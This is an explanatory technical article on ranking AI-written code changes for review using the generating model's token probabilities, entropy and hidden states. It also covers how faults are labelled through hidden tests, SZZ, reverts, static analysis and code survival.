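# Flagging likely-faulty AI-written code using signals from the generating model

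## The task of choosing which AI-written changes to inspect

Flagging AI-written code means marking which changes from language models and coding agents, or which lines within them, deserve a careful look before anyone accepts the change. A change is a unit of code submitted for acceptance as a whole, such as a commit or a pull request. A fault is a defect that makes the code behave wrongly or insecurely, whether or not anyone has noticed it yet. Engineers were ranking changes by risk long before language models wrote any of them. Now a model often writes the code, and this generating model also produces numerical data about how it arrived at each line.

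Reviewers need to choose which changes to inspect because the volume of code is growing. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude, the company's own model, had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May. The figure counts lines that reached production, and before February 2025 it was in the low single digits. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark think this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but they also call human review "a new bottleneck". *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes similar pressure on review at Meta. Over one year, the average human-landed change roughly doubled in size and the number of changes per developer rose 51%, while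 the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Two AI-heavy companies might not be typical. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms and estimated the effect of AI tools from differences in when firms adopted them. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) cites figures from a November update in which pull requests rose 35.7%, time to approval rose 56.1%, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Bug reports are a loose proxy for faults, but these figures suggest that reviewers were still catching many of them, though changes took longer to approve. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that successive generations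 of AI tools raised developers' commits by 180% but their releases by only 30%.

Adding an AI reviewer may not help developers keep up with code review. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI review and having less trouble keeping up. But developers there considered prioritising reviewers' attention one of the most useful strategies.

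Automated tests screen most changes but miss some faults. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, an agent's patch counts as a success if it passes the project's tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents and rejected 2,184, or about one in five. This figure is approximate because any count of faults depends on how they are labelled. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 90 patches with labels from these tests and overturned eight of 60 rejections and three of 30 acceptances. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier, lower estimate of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems.

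The gap is wider for security. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier agents 450 programming tasks built from real vulnerabilities. The instructions described the desired function but did not mention security. The agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best agent wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. This rate does not carry over to ordinary changes, because every task involved code that had once contained a vulnerability, but it does show that passing functional tests is weak evidence that code is secure.

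### How a model produces a change

A language model writes code in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a keyword, an operator or part of a name. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and everything written so far. The surrounding software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

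Suppose the text so far ends in `while i` and the two serious candidates are `<` and `<=`. One of them makes the loop run once too often. If the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the log probability of either is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it gives one of them 0.99, that token's log probability is −0.01. Values closer to zero mean more confidence, as Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains. Token entropy describes the whole distribution at one position instead of the chosen token alone:

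H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

The even split gives an entropy of 0.69, and the 0.99 to 0.01 split gives about 0.06. Single tokens matter in code because one wrong operator can break an entire program, whereas a reader can usually understand a sentence with one wrong word. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) calls this token fragility. Entropy measures only how uncertain the model was about the next token, so an even split between two names for a new variable also scores 0.69, even though either name would work.

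The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector using the preceding tokens. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the final layer's hidden state, but earlier layers may hold information that barely affects the output. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict one property, such as correctness, from the hidden states.

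A coding agent runs a language model in a loop. Software lets the model read files, edit them, run commands and see the results, after which the model may issue another command. Adams and colleagues describe Meta's agent RACER, which picks up a task, generates the change in a sandbox, runs verification steps, retries when the build, tests or static analysis fail, and submits the result to developers. An agent run is one such attempt, including all its reasoning, edits, commands and outputs. Much of that text does not appear in the submitted change, so anyone who wants to score a change from the model's probabilities has to decide whether to count discarded edits and reasoning.

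### Where warnings come from and who can see them

Warnings about a change can come from the generating model, from measurable properties of the change, or from a reviewer. Signals from the model include its token probabilities and hidden states, the agreement among its repeated answers, its rating of its own work, and the record of the run. The measurable properties include the number of lines altered, the complexity of the code and the history of the files. Measuring them requires no access to the model, so they are the natural baseline. A reviewer, human or automated, reads the code and reports problems, which takes some of the effort that flags are meant to save. In practice, these sources overlap. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of review tools, in which 47% said their organisations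 rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote.

A model's developer can record all of its signals, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) on their own machines. A customer who uses a closed model through a programming interface (API) gets the text and sometimes log probabilities for the most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities on request.

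Among the best-known closed models, access to log probabilities varies by model and by setting. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google provides the top 20 log probabilities, OpenAI provides none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never provided any. But one developer in the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* obtained them from those two OpenAI models with reasoning switched off, while *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that they are unavailable for reasoning models. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* describes Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returning none, although the older 2.5 Flash did. A team whose closed agent works with reasoning on should probably plan to have only the model's text to work with.

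Anyone with access only to a model's text can still ask it the same question several times or ask how sure it is, but the text leaves out some information. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, showed open-weight models a vulnerable function and its repaired version and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each. The models gave the same answer for both versions in 72% to 97% of the pairs. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" still differed within a pair, so they could be used for ranking, though the ranking was often no better than chance. For teams that use a closed agent, Wiryadi proposes running an open-weight model as a reviewer over the agent's code and reading the reviewer's hidden states. Those states come from the reviewer, so they don't directly record how the agent chose its tokens.

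### Judging a set of risk scores

A flagging system usually gives each change a risk score. Sorting by the score produces a ranking, and a threshold turns the ranking into flags. Take five changes whose true condition came to light later:

| Change | Risk score | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | faulty |
| B | 0.7 | sound |
| C | 0.6 | faulty |
| D | 0.3 | sound |
| E | 0.1 | sound |

Precision is the share of flagged changes that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty changes that are flagged. With a threshold of 0.8, only A is flagged, so precision is 1 out of 1 and recall is 1 out of 2. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 also flags B and C, which raises recall to 2 out of 2 but lowers precision to 2 out of 3. The reviewer then has three changes to read instead of one.

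AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of the ranking without setting a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty change scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. In the example, the two faulty changes (A and C) and three sound ones (B, D and E) form six faulty-sound pairs. A outranks all three sound changes, and C outranks D and E but not B. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

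When faults are rare, precision can be poor even if the AUROC is good. Suppose there were ten sound changes at each of B's, D's and E's scores, and still only two faulty ones. The AUROC would remain 0.83, and a threshold of 0.5 would still catch both faults, but it would flag 12 changes, and precision would drop from 67% to 17%. Adams and colleagues give an example target for Meta's risk model, which is to flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause production incidents, a recall of 0.6. If one change in a thousand caused an incident, precision at that setting would be below 1%.

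Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the changes scored 0.7 turn out to be faulty. The five scores above add up to 2.6 expected faults, which is close to the actual two, but five changes are far too few to judge calibration. Halving every score would cut the expected number to 1.3 without changing the ranking or the AUROC. Calibration matters to a team that wants to set a threshold in advance or weigh the risk of a change against the time needed to read it. Many signals from models only rank changes, and Wiryadi says the main step remaining before deployment is to build a calibrated detector with an absolute threshold.

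### Three kinds of fault

Some faults occur when the model spreads its probability over several tokens, such as `<` and `<=`, at a position that decides whether the program works, and then generates the wrong one. Repeated attempts would tend to differ at that position. Model signals have their best chance of flagging faults like this, because the uncertainty occurs at the defect itself.

In other cases the model gave the faulty code a high probability and would write much the same code again. Agents can also share a mistake widely, as they did on an issue in Django, a Python web framework. The task was to make the PostgreSQL client pass the database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The official fix converts the password to a string first. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that left out the conversion and still passed, because the original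 test tried only a password that was already a string. They did not measure the agents' confidence, so the case does not prove that the token probabilities were high, but it does show that many attempts can agree on the same error. When a model writes a fault confidently and repeatedly, the warning has to come from something other than low probabilities or disagreement among attempts, perhaps from hidden states or from a reviewer who thinks to try a number as the password.

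Code can also do exactly what the request asked and still be insecure. In one task from Wu and colleagues, the agent Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java service that imports archives. The specification required each entry to be "parsed as YAML into a mapping" (YAML is a text format for data). The agent read eleven files for context, wrote a 207-line class, compiled the project, and extended its own test from 27 to 33 checks after finding and fixing an edge case with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used the YAML parser's default setting, which lets an uploaded file choose which Java classes the server instantiates. Two other agents chose the safe setting and passed all the tests.

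A model may be unsure or confident when it writes working but vulnerable code. These faults differ from others because a signal of success at the stated task won't necessarily detect them. The number of steps was also a poor guide, since most agents took about as many steps to produce secure solutions as working but vulnerable ones. Wu and colleagues also reran four agents with one added sentence asking for secure code. The share of tasks for which GPT-5.6-Sol produced code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other agents gained more than 15 points, so part of the weakness came from not asking for security. Faults that expose private data, or that let an attacker direct a server's requests to forbidden destinations, remained almost as common as before.

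## Deciding which changes count as faulty

Training a flagging method or measuring its AUROC requires changes already labelled faulty or sound. No complete set of labels exists because some faults have not been found yet, so researchers rely on indirect signs. They count a change as faulty if it fails hidden tests, if a later bug fix traces back to it, if someone reverts it, if it triggers new static-analysis warnings, or if its lines are soon removed. Problems that reviewers report can also serve as labels.

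All of these mislabel some changes, which affects the measured quality of any detector. Suppose that a share a of the changes labelled faulty are really sound, and a share b of those labelled sound are really faulty. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b).

For the patches rechecked in *More Effort or a Different Model?*, *a* was about 0.13 and *b* was 0.10. With labels like these, a detector whose true AUROC is 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of about 0.73. Random labelling mistakes pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 without changing the detectors' order, but mistakes that depend on the detectors' scores can favour one detector over another.

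### Hidden test suites

A benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified labels each change by running tests hidden from the agent, and the label is available as soon as the tests finish. The same tests check every attempt at a task, so researchers can compare those attempts without having to adjust for task difficulty.

Weak tests pass faulty code, as with the Django patches that handled only a string password. Narrow tests can reject a sound patch because it differs from the official fix in a detail the issue never specified. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) lists two known problems of older benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks: wrong reference answers and contamination, where a model has already seen the answers in training. A model may well give high probabilities to a solution it remembers, so a detector based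 on the model's confidence could look better on a contaminated benchmark than on new code.

Failure rates on benchmarks also don't apply to merged code, which has often passed a project's own tests and some review. Ordinary projects have no hidden tests, so researchers look for faults in the project's history instead.

### Tracing a bug fix back to its source

The usual method is SZZ, a procedure from 2005 that starts from a bug fix and works back to the change that introduced the bug. Take three commits to the same file:

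| Commit | Message | Loop condition after the commit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Add table export | `while i < len(rows)` |
| B | Include the final row | `while i <= len(rows)` |
| C | Fix crash at end of export | `while i < len(rows)` |

1. SZZ needs a bug fix to start from. Researchers often search commit messages for words such as "fix" or "crash", which picks out C.
2. SZZ lists the lines that C deleted or modified, which here means only the loop condition.
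3. It runs `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last touched each line, on the version of the file just before C. The command returns B.
4. SZZ labels B as the commit that introduced the fault. A keeps the label "sound".

Small changes to the example break the procedure. If A had written `<=` and B had only altered the indentation, `git blame` would still return B. If C had stopped the crash by adding a check without changing the old lines, SZZ would have no line to trace. If the fault were in another file, such as the one that loads the rows, SZZ would search the wrong history. And if nobody had noticed the crash yet, there would be no C, and B would count as sound.

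*AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes variants of SZZ that skip blank lines, comments, merges and some refactorings, which helps with the indentation problem. The other gaps are harder to close. In a dataset of Linux kernel bugs whose origins developers had recorded, 17.47% of fixes changed no existing line and 7.20% were in a different file from the fault. Any method that relies on `git blame` will therefore miss nearly a quarter of the fault-introducing commits. The best earlier method, which uses a language model to judge the candidates that `git blame` returns, had a recall of only 0.552 on the kernel data, so it missed almost half of the fault-introducing commits.

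Lyu and colleagues replaced the predefined procedure with an agent. The agent still starts from a fix, so it can't trace a bug that nobody has fixed. For up to 15 turns, it can search the whole repository, trace the history of a function or look for commits that added a particular name. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was up to 27.2% higher than the earlier method's. Recall rose by up to 60% for fixes that change no existing line and by up to 300% for faults in a different file from the fix.

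### What SZZ shows about agents

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) applied SZZ to pull requests in popular Python projects. The requests came from AIDev, a dataset that records which of five agents opened each one. They divided each project's period of agent use into quarters and drew equal numbers of merged agent and human requests from each quarter, for a total of 2,275 of each type. In every quarter, a smaller share of agent requests than human requests contained a commit that SZZ identified as the cause of a later bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the fourth quarter (p = 0.021), where it was still tiny (Cramér's V = 0.068, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1).

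Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a standard SZZ tool that, in an earlier test they cite, had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.39, meaning that about six in ten of the commits it flagged were flagged wrongly. With a = 0.61 in the formula above, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 could score at most 0.62. The same noise would make a real difference between agents and humans look smaller, so the near-tie in this study doesn't rule out such a difference. The agents' share also fell between the second and third quarters. The researchers suggest that reviewers and models had improved, but bugs in later requests also had less time to surface.

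Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, used a rougher measure in a census of more than 180 million repositories. For each bug fix by a human, they checked whether the previous commit to the same file came from an agent. They divided the share of fixes that followed an agent's commit by that agent's share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 means the agent's commits precede bug fixes as often as chance predicts. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

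In a check on 357 cases, the measure agreed with line-level SZZ 99% of the time on whether an agent or a human had introduced the bug. But line-level SZZ attributed the bug to an agent in only 1.1% of these cases (about four), so a method that always attributed it to a human would have agreed about as often.

A low ratio can also come from timing alone. Suppose a project had 1,800 human commits before it adopted an agent, followed by 100 human and 100 agent commits in random order, and one human commit in ten was a bug fix. The agent wrote 5% of all commits. Only ten of the 190 human fixes came after adoption, and about five of those would follow an agent's commit, or 2.6% of all human fixes. Dividing 2.6% by 5% gives a ratio of 0.53, even if agents and humans introduced faults at the same rate. Because Khosravani and Mockus divide by the agent's overall share of commits, their low ratios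 are weak evidence that agents introduce fewer faults.

### Reverts and static-analysis warnings

A revert, which is a commit that undoes an earlier one, is easy to find because Git's default message names the earlier commit. *When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug et al., 2026) found at least one reverting commit in 2.66% of 33,580 pull requests from five agents. The study also examined why developers had made 500 of the reverts. Functional incorrectness accounted for 22.13%, side effects and overengineering for 22.33%, code quality for 17.71% and trouble with dependencies for 12.47%. A revert therefore often marks working code that the project doesn't want. Counting only reverts also misses any fault that a developer repairs with a small patch.

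The revert rate ranged from 0.7% for OpenAI's Codex to 7.6% for GitHub Copilot. This gap may partly reflect the number of commits in each pull request, since more commits give more chances for a revert, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that Copilot's requests typically had far more commits than Codex's. Khosravani and Mockus compared agents with humans in the same projects and found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of the human ones. OpenHands had a higher revert rate than humans, at 1.38% against 1.03%.

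Static-analysis tools look for suspicious patterns without running the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) ran three of these tools on the files before and after each of 302,579 AI-authored commits. It counted a warning as introduced by a commit if the warning was new and on a line that the commit had changed. Of the 484,366 warnings it found, 89.3% were code smells, which are patterns such as unused variables that make code harder to maintain but may not make it misbehave. Correctness problems made up 6.0% and security problems 4.7%.

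The apparent fault rate depends heavily on which warnings count. About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one warning of any type, but only 0.5% introduced a correctness warning. Two of the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand, and 85.9% were real issues. Because the check started from warnings, it doesn't show how many faults the tools missed. In one of the real issues, the agent Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, `cache`, so the program crashed whenever it reached that line. Static analysis is good at finding mistakes like this, but it would probably miss a `<=` where the program needed `<`.

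Liu and colleagues then looked for each warning in the latest version of the project and found that 22.7% of the 464,900 they could track were still there. Some warnings may have disappeared because a developer removed the code for an unrelated reason, and some of the remaining ones may be harmless. The study didn't compare AI-authored commits with human ones, so it can't show whether they are worse. The AI-authored commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

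### How long code survives

Instead of searching for bugs, researchers can measure how long merged lines last before someone changes them. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. It followed each line until a later commit modified it or until the end of 2025, which was at least five months after the merge. It then estimated a hazard ratio, which compares the rate at which unmodified agent lines get modified with the rate for unmodified human lines in the same project. A ratio below 1 means agent lines tend to last longer.

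By the end of the period, later commits had modified 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines. The hazard ratio for agent code relative to human code was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). The difference came from Copilot (hazard ratio 0.75) and Codex (0.69), while Devin's code lasted about as long as human code. Cursor and Claude Code had too few pull requests to judge.

These figures weight every pull request equally. Weighting every line equally instead gives a ratio of 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference is no longer significant. To show why weighting matters, Rahman and colleagues invent a project in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines and 99 others add ten lines each. Reformatting the large one a week later would change 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests.

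A line of code may go unchanged because it's correct or because nobody has looked at it. Rahman and colleagues therefore sorted the modifying commits by purpose, using keywords in their messages. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code and 32.5% of those that modified human code, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Keyword matching is crude, however. When the researchers let "auth", a keyword for security work, match inside longer words, it also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. This raised the apparent share of testing and security work on agent code from 3.9% to 29.7%.

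In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) checked keyword rules against 618 labels assigned by people. The rules agreed poorly with the labels, with a kappa of 0.38 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), whereas language models reached 0.69 to 0.72. The slightly higher share of bug fixes for agent code could easily be a product of the keywords.

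Another weakness of survival as a fault label is that it mostly picks out busy files. Later commits touched 79.7% of the files that agents had changed. Rahman and colleagues could predict which ones with an AUROC of 0.78 from just the file's size and its number of recent changes, while models that read the code reached only 0.70. Those models were even worse at predicting which lines would change, with an AUROC of 0.546, about the same as ranking lines by length (0.552).

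Popescu and colleagues found that agent code was less stable than human code. They sampled 1,560 commits from each of five agents and from humans, usually the first commit in a merged pull request, and checked the code three days, one week and three weeks later. Human commits kept all of their added lines more often than any agent's did, and agent commits had more churn. The effects were small, with a Cliff's delta (which runs from −1 to 1) between −0.05 and −0.14 for line survival.

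Larger commits are less likely to keep every line. If each line independently had a 0.1% chance of changing, 94% of 60-line commits would remain intact, but only 69% of 376-line commits would. In the same dataset, the median human pull request is 60 lines and the median Claude Code pull request is 376, so size could explain some of the difference in survival.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from counting different events. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, also followed lines after merging. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, they found that agent lines disappeared at about the same rate as human ones (a hazard ratio of 1.11, not significant), but bug fixes replaced agent lines more often (1.49). Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, likewise found a follow-up fix within 30 days for 3.68%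 of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones. The SZZ studies point the other way, although they also start from bug fixes. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, agent and human lines again disappeared at similar rates overall, but the result for bug fixes depended on how they classified the commits.

The length of follow-up also matters. In *Will It Survive?*, agent and human lines changed at about the same rate for the first two weeks (a ratio of 1.01), and the advantage for agents was largest after 90 days (0.65). A three-week study like Popescu and colleagues' would miss most of this difference, along with slow repairs such as the fix for Devin's undefined variable, which took 42 days. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 33,596 agent and 4,027 human pull requests for 90 days and found that, on several measures, agents differed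 more from each other than from humans. A study's result can therefore depend on which agents dominate its sample.

Agents and humans also do different work. *Will It Survive?* found that 35.6% of the lines written by Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were in test files, compared with 24.1% of human lines. Lines in test files change less often. Even a single agent's work varies with how people use it. Khosravani and Mockus found that Devin's pull requests were 45% new features and 27% fixes, while its direct commits were 21% new features and 46% fixes. Review practices also differ between projects. Across 177 projects, Xia and Miller found that each additional ten percentage points of code merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance burden from agent code.

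It is also not always clear who wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 pull requests attributed to agents in AIDev. Agents made all the substantive changes in 67.1%, agents and humans both contributed to 21.8%, and humans did all the work in 6.2%. Agent-written code also gets counted as human-written. Khosravani and Mockus identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but a search for its bot account alone would have found only 3.3% of them. Mislabeling in either direction tends to hide any real difference between agent and human code.

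The choice of statistical method can change the result even when the lines and their attribution stay the same. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of their survival analysis. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed Devin's code changing sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, which is no more than they got after shuffling the labels at random. For the other agents, mostly Copilot, the difference varied in size across versions but kept the same direction.

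The differences between merged agent code and merged human code are mostly small, and their direction depends on which label is used to define faulty code. They don't establish that either kind is more faulty, so an agent having written a change is a poor reason to flag it.

### How the label can reverse a ranking

The choice of label can also change which detector looks better. Suppose a team is comparing two detectors. One scores a change by how uncertain the model was while writing it, and the other by how often the file has changed recently. The team has five changes, with hidden-test results and a record of later bug fixes for each:

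| Change | Uncertainty score | File-history score | Hidden tests | Later bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | fail | no |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | fail | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | pass | yes |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | pass | no |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | pass | no |

If a change counts as faulty when it fails the tests, changes 1 and 2 are faulty. The uncertainty score ranks both above the other three, for an AUROC of 1.0, while file history ranks only three of the six pairs correctly, for 0.5. If a change counts as faulty when it later needs a bug fix, changes 2 and 3 are faulty, file history scores 1.0, and uncertainty drops to 0.67.

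Both labels could miss faults. Change 1 may be in a part of the program that people rarely use, so nobody has run into its fault, and the tests may not cover the fault in change 3. If all three changes are faulty, uncertainty scores 1.0 and file history 0.83, and a team that relied on later fixes alone would choose the worse detector. But the test that change 1 failed may have been too narrow, in which case the labels based on later fixes are correct.

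Errors like these don't average out in a larger sample, because they depend on the scores. People run into faults sooner in code they use and edit often, so labels based on later fixes probably favour detectors that look at file history. A team with both labels can read the changes on which the labels disagree (here, only changes 1 and 3) before deciding which detector to trust.

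## Scoring code from the model's token probabilities

A team can use labelled changes to test which model signals predict faults. Token probabilities take the least extra work to try because the model already computes them for every token it writes. Even a short program can have hundreds of tokens, so the first step is to combine their probabilities into one risk score.

### Five ways to compute a score

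In the table below, L is the number of tokens in the program, p is the probability of the token the model wrote, and H is the token entropy at that position. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues tested the first three scores in *Functional Entropy* (2026). *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) defines the fourth, and *Code Is More Than Text* proposes the fifth.

| Score | Formula | What it assumes |
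|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised sequence probability | (product of all p)^(1/L) | Every token matters equally |
| Minimum token probability | smallest p | The least likely token shows whether the program works |
| Probability margin | average of (highest − second-highest probability) | Faults are more likely when the model often had a close second choice |
| Mean token entropy | (sum of all H) / L | Uncertainty matters equally wherever it occurs |
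| Top-K entropy | average of the K largest H | A few very uncertain positions show whether the program works |

Low values of the first three scores suggest a fault, as do high values of the two entropies. The first score uses a root because the product of the token probabilities shrinks as the program gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.37 for a 100-token program and 0.13 for a 200-token one, but the root is 0.99 for both.

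A single doubtful token barely affects scores that average over the whole program. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens. For 99 of them, it gives the chosen token a probability of 0.99 and one alternative 0.01, but in a loop condition it splits evenly between `<` and `<=`. That split lowers the length-normalised probability from 0.990 to 0.983 and the average margin from 0.98 to 0.97, but it lowers the minimum token probability from 0.99 to 0.50.

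Averaging entropy over all tokens can also reverse a comparison between two programs. In program A, 97 of the 100 tokens have an entropy of 0.05, and the other three have entropies of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7. Every token in program B has an entropy of 0.10. A looks safer than B by mean entropy (0.0765 against 0.10) but much riskier by the average of the three highest entropies (0.93 against 0.10). Adding another 900 tokens at 0.05 to A would lower its mean to 0.053 without changing its top-3 average.

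Because one wrong token can break a program, *Code Is More Than Text* argues that a score for code should focus on the few positions where such an error is likely. Most other tokens are routine, such as brackets, keywords and names the model has already used, and averaging over them dilutes the uncertainty at those positions. Using several positions instead of one also makes the score less sensitive to a single harmless spike in uncertainty, such as one caused by an arbitrary choice of variable name.

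The weakness of scores based on extremes is that they depend on length. Suppose one token in a hundred has an entropy above 1, in sound and faulty code alike. The chance of finding at least one such token is 39% in a 50-token program and 99% in a 500-token one, so longer programs tend to look riskier. Longer code does have more room for faults, but a line count already reflects that. Real changes vary widely in size, so a minimum or top-K score is worth using on them only if combining it with size predicts faults better than size alone.

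Entropy is also harder to compute than the probability of the chosen token, because it depends on the probabilities of all the alternatives and an API may return only the top few. Bouchard and colleagues rescale the returned probabilities so that they add up to 1. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) instead assigns the remaining probability to a single "other" token. Both methods underestimate entropy when the remainder is spread over many tokens. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and twenty more have 0.01 each, the true entropy is 1.55. With only the top two available, the "other" token gives 0.95 and rescaling gives 0.56. Entropies are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of returned tokens.

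The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, can also affect the scores. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities of two possible tokens from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.84 and 0.16. If the software records probabilities after applying the temperature, the same model will look more confident at the lower setting.

### How well the scores rank programs

*Code Is More Than Text* tested top-5 entropy on five open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote one Python program per problem, always choosing the most probable token, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the hidden tests. The problems came from four benchmarks: the introductory and interview sets of APPS (1,000 each), HumanEval (164) and MBPP (500). The table shows the AUROC of top-5 entropy on each benchmark, its average, and the average for mean entropy.

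| Model | APPS intro | APPS interview | HumanEval | MBPP | Average | Mean entropy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.813 | 0.798 | 0.729 | 0.570 | 0.728 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.573 | 0.616 | 0.613 | 0.592 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.807 | 0.756 | 0.591 | 0.599 | 0.688 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.637 | 0.634 | 0.466 | 0.616 | 0.588 | 0.483 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.701 | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.614 | 0.673 | 0.547 |

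Top-5 entropy beat mean entropy in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, which is good evidence for focusing on the most uncertain positions. The AUROC, averaged over models and benchmarks, rose as K went from 1 to 5 and then levelled off. Top-5 entropy also beat mean entropy for Qwen3-Coder-30B in C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, scoring between 0.625 and 0.690, compared with between 0.510 and 0.624 for mean entropy.

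The absolute results are much less consistent. Top-5 entropy worked well for Qwen3-14B on the APPS problems but was only slightly better than guessing for the larger Qwen3-32B on the introductory set, so a result for one model may not hold for another, even in the same family. The HumanEval figures are also noisy because DeepSeek-Coder-V2 failed only 31 of those problems and Qwen3-Coder-30B only nine. The 0.466 is therefore weak evidence that the score does worse than guessing.

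Because each model wrote only one program per problem, some of the AUROC may come from the scores separating hard problems from easy ones. That would still help a reviewer decide which tasks to look at, but not choose between two attempts at the same task.

The prompt asked for brief comments, so the researchers could also compute the score separately for code and comments. For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC averaged over the four benchmarks was 0.716 for code tokens and 0.375 for comment tokens. A value below 0.5 means that programs whose comments had higher entropy were more often correct. The study doesn't establish why, but a comment can be worded in many ways without affecting what the program does, so high entropy there gives little reason to expect a fault.

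Using all tokens gave 0.728, slightly better than code alone, and *Code Is More Than Text* recommends keeping the comments. The gain of 0.012 was measured on only one model, though, so a team whose model writes long comments should probably test scoring with and without them on its own code.

Top-5 entropy is attractive mainly because it takes little computation. It needs only one generated program and took 2.29 seconds per HumanEval problem with Qwen3-14B, while a method that compares several generated programs took 7.10 seconds. Combining entropy with two other signals in the study, agreement between solution plans and the results of tests the model writes for itself, improved the ranking.

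Bouchard and colleagues found that extreme values have a similar advantage in closed models. Their best token score was minimum token negentropy. To compute it, they take the entropy over the top few candidates at each position, rescale it so that 1 means complete certainty and 0 means an even split, and use the lowest value in the program. This is close to top-K entropy with K = 1. They tested it on 1,055 Python problems, 386 Java problems and 270 SQL problems. Each cell below gives the AUROC of length-normalised sequence probability, then that of minimum token negentropy.

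| Model | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.580 / 0.770 | 0.588 / 0.644 | 0.529 / 0.623 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.691 / 0.766 | 0.551 / 0.652 | 0.554 / 0.654 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.761 / 0.797 | 0.637 / 0.674 | 0.658 / 0.712 |
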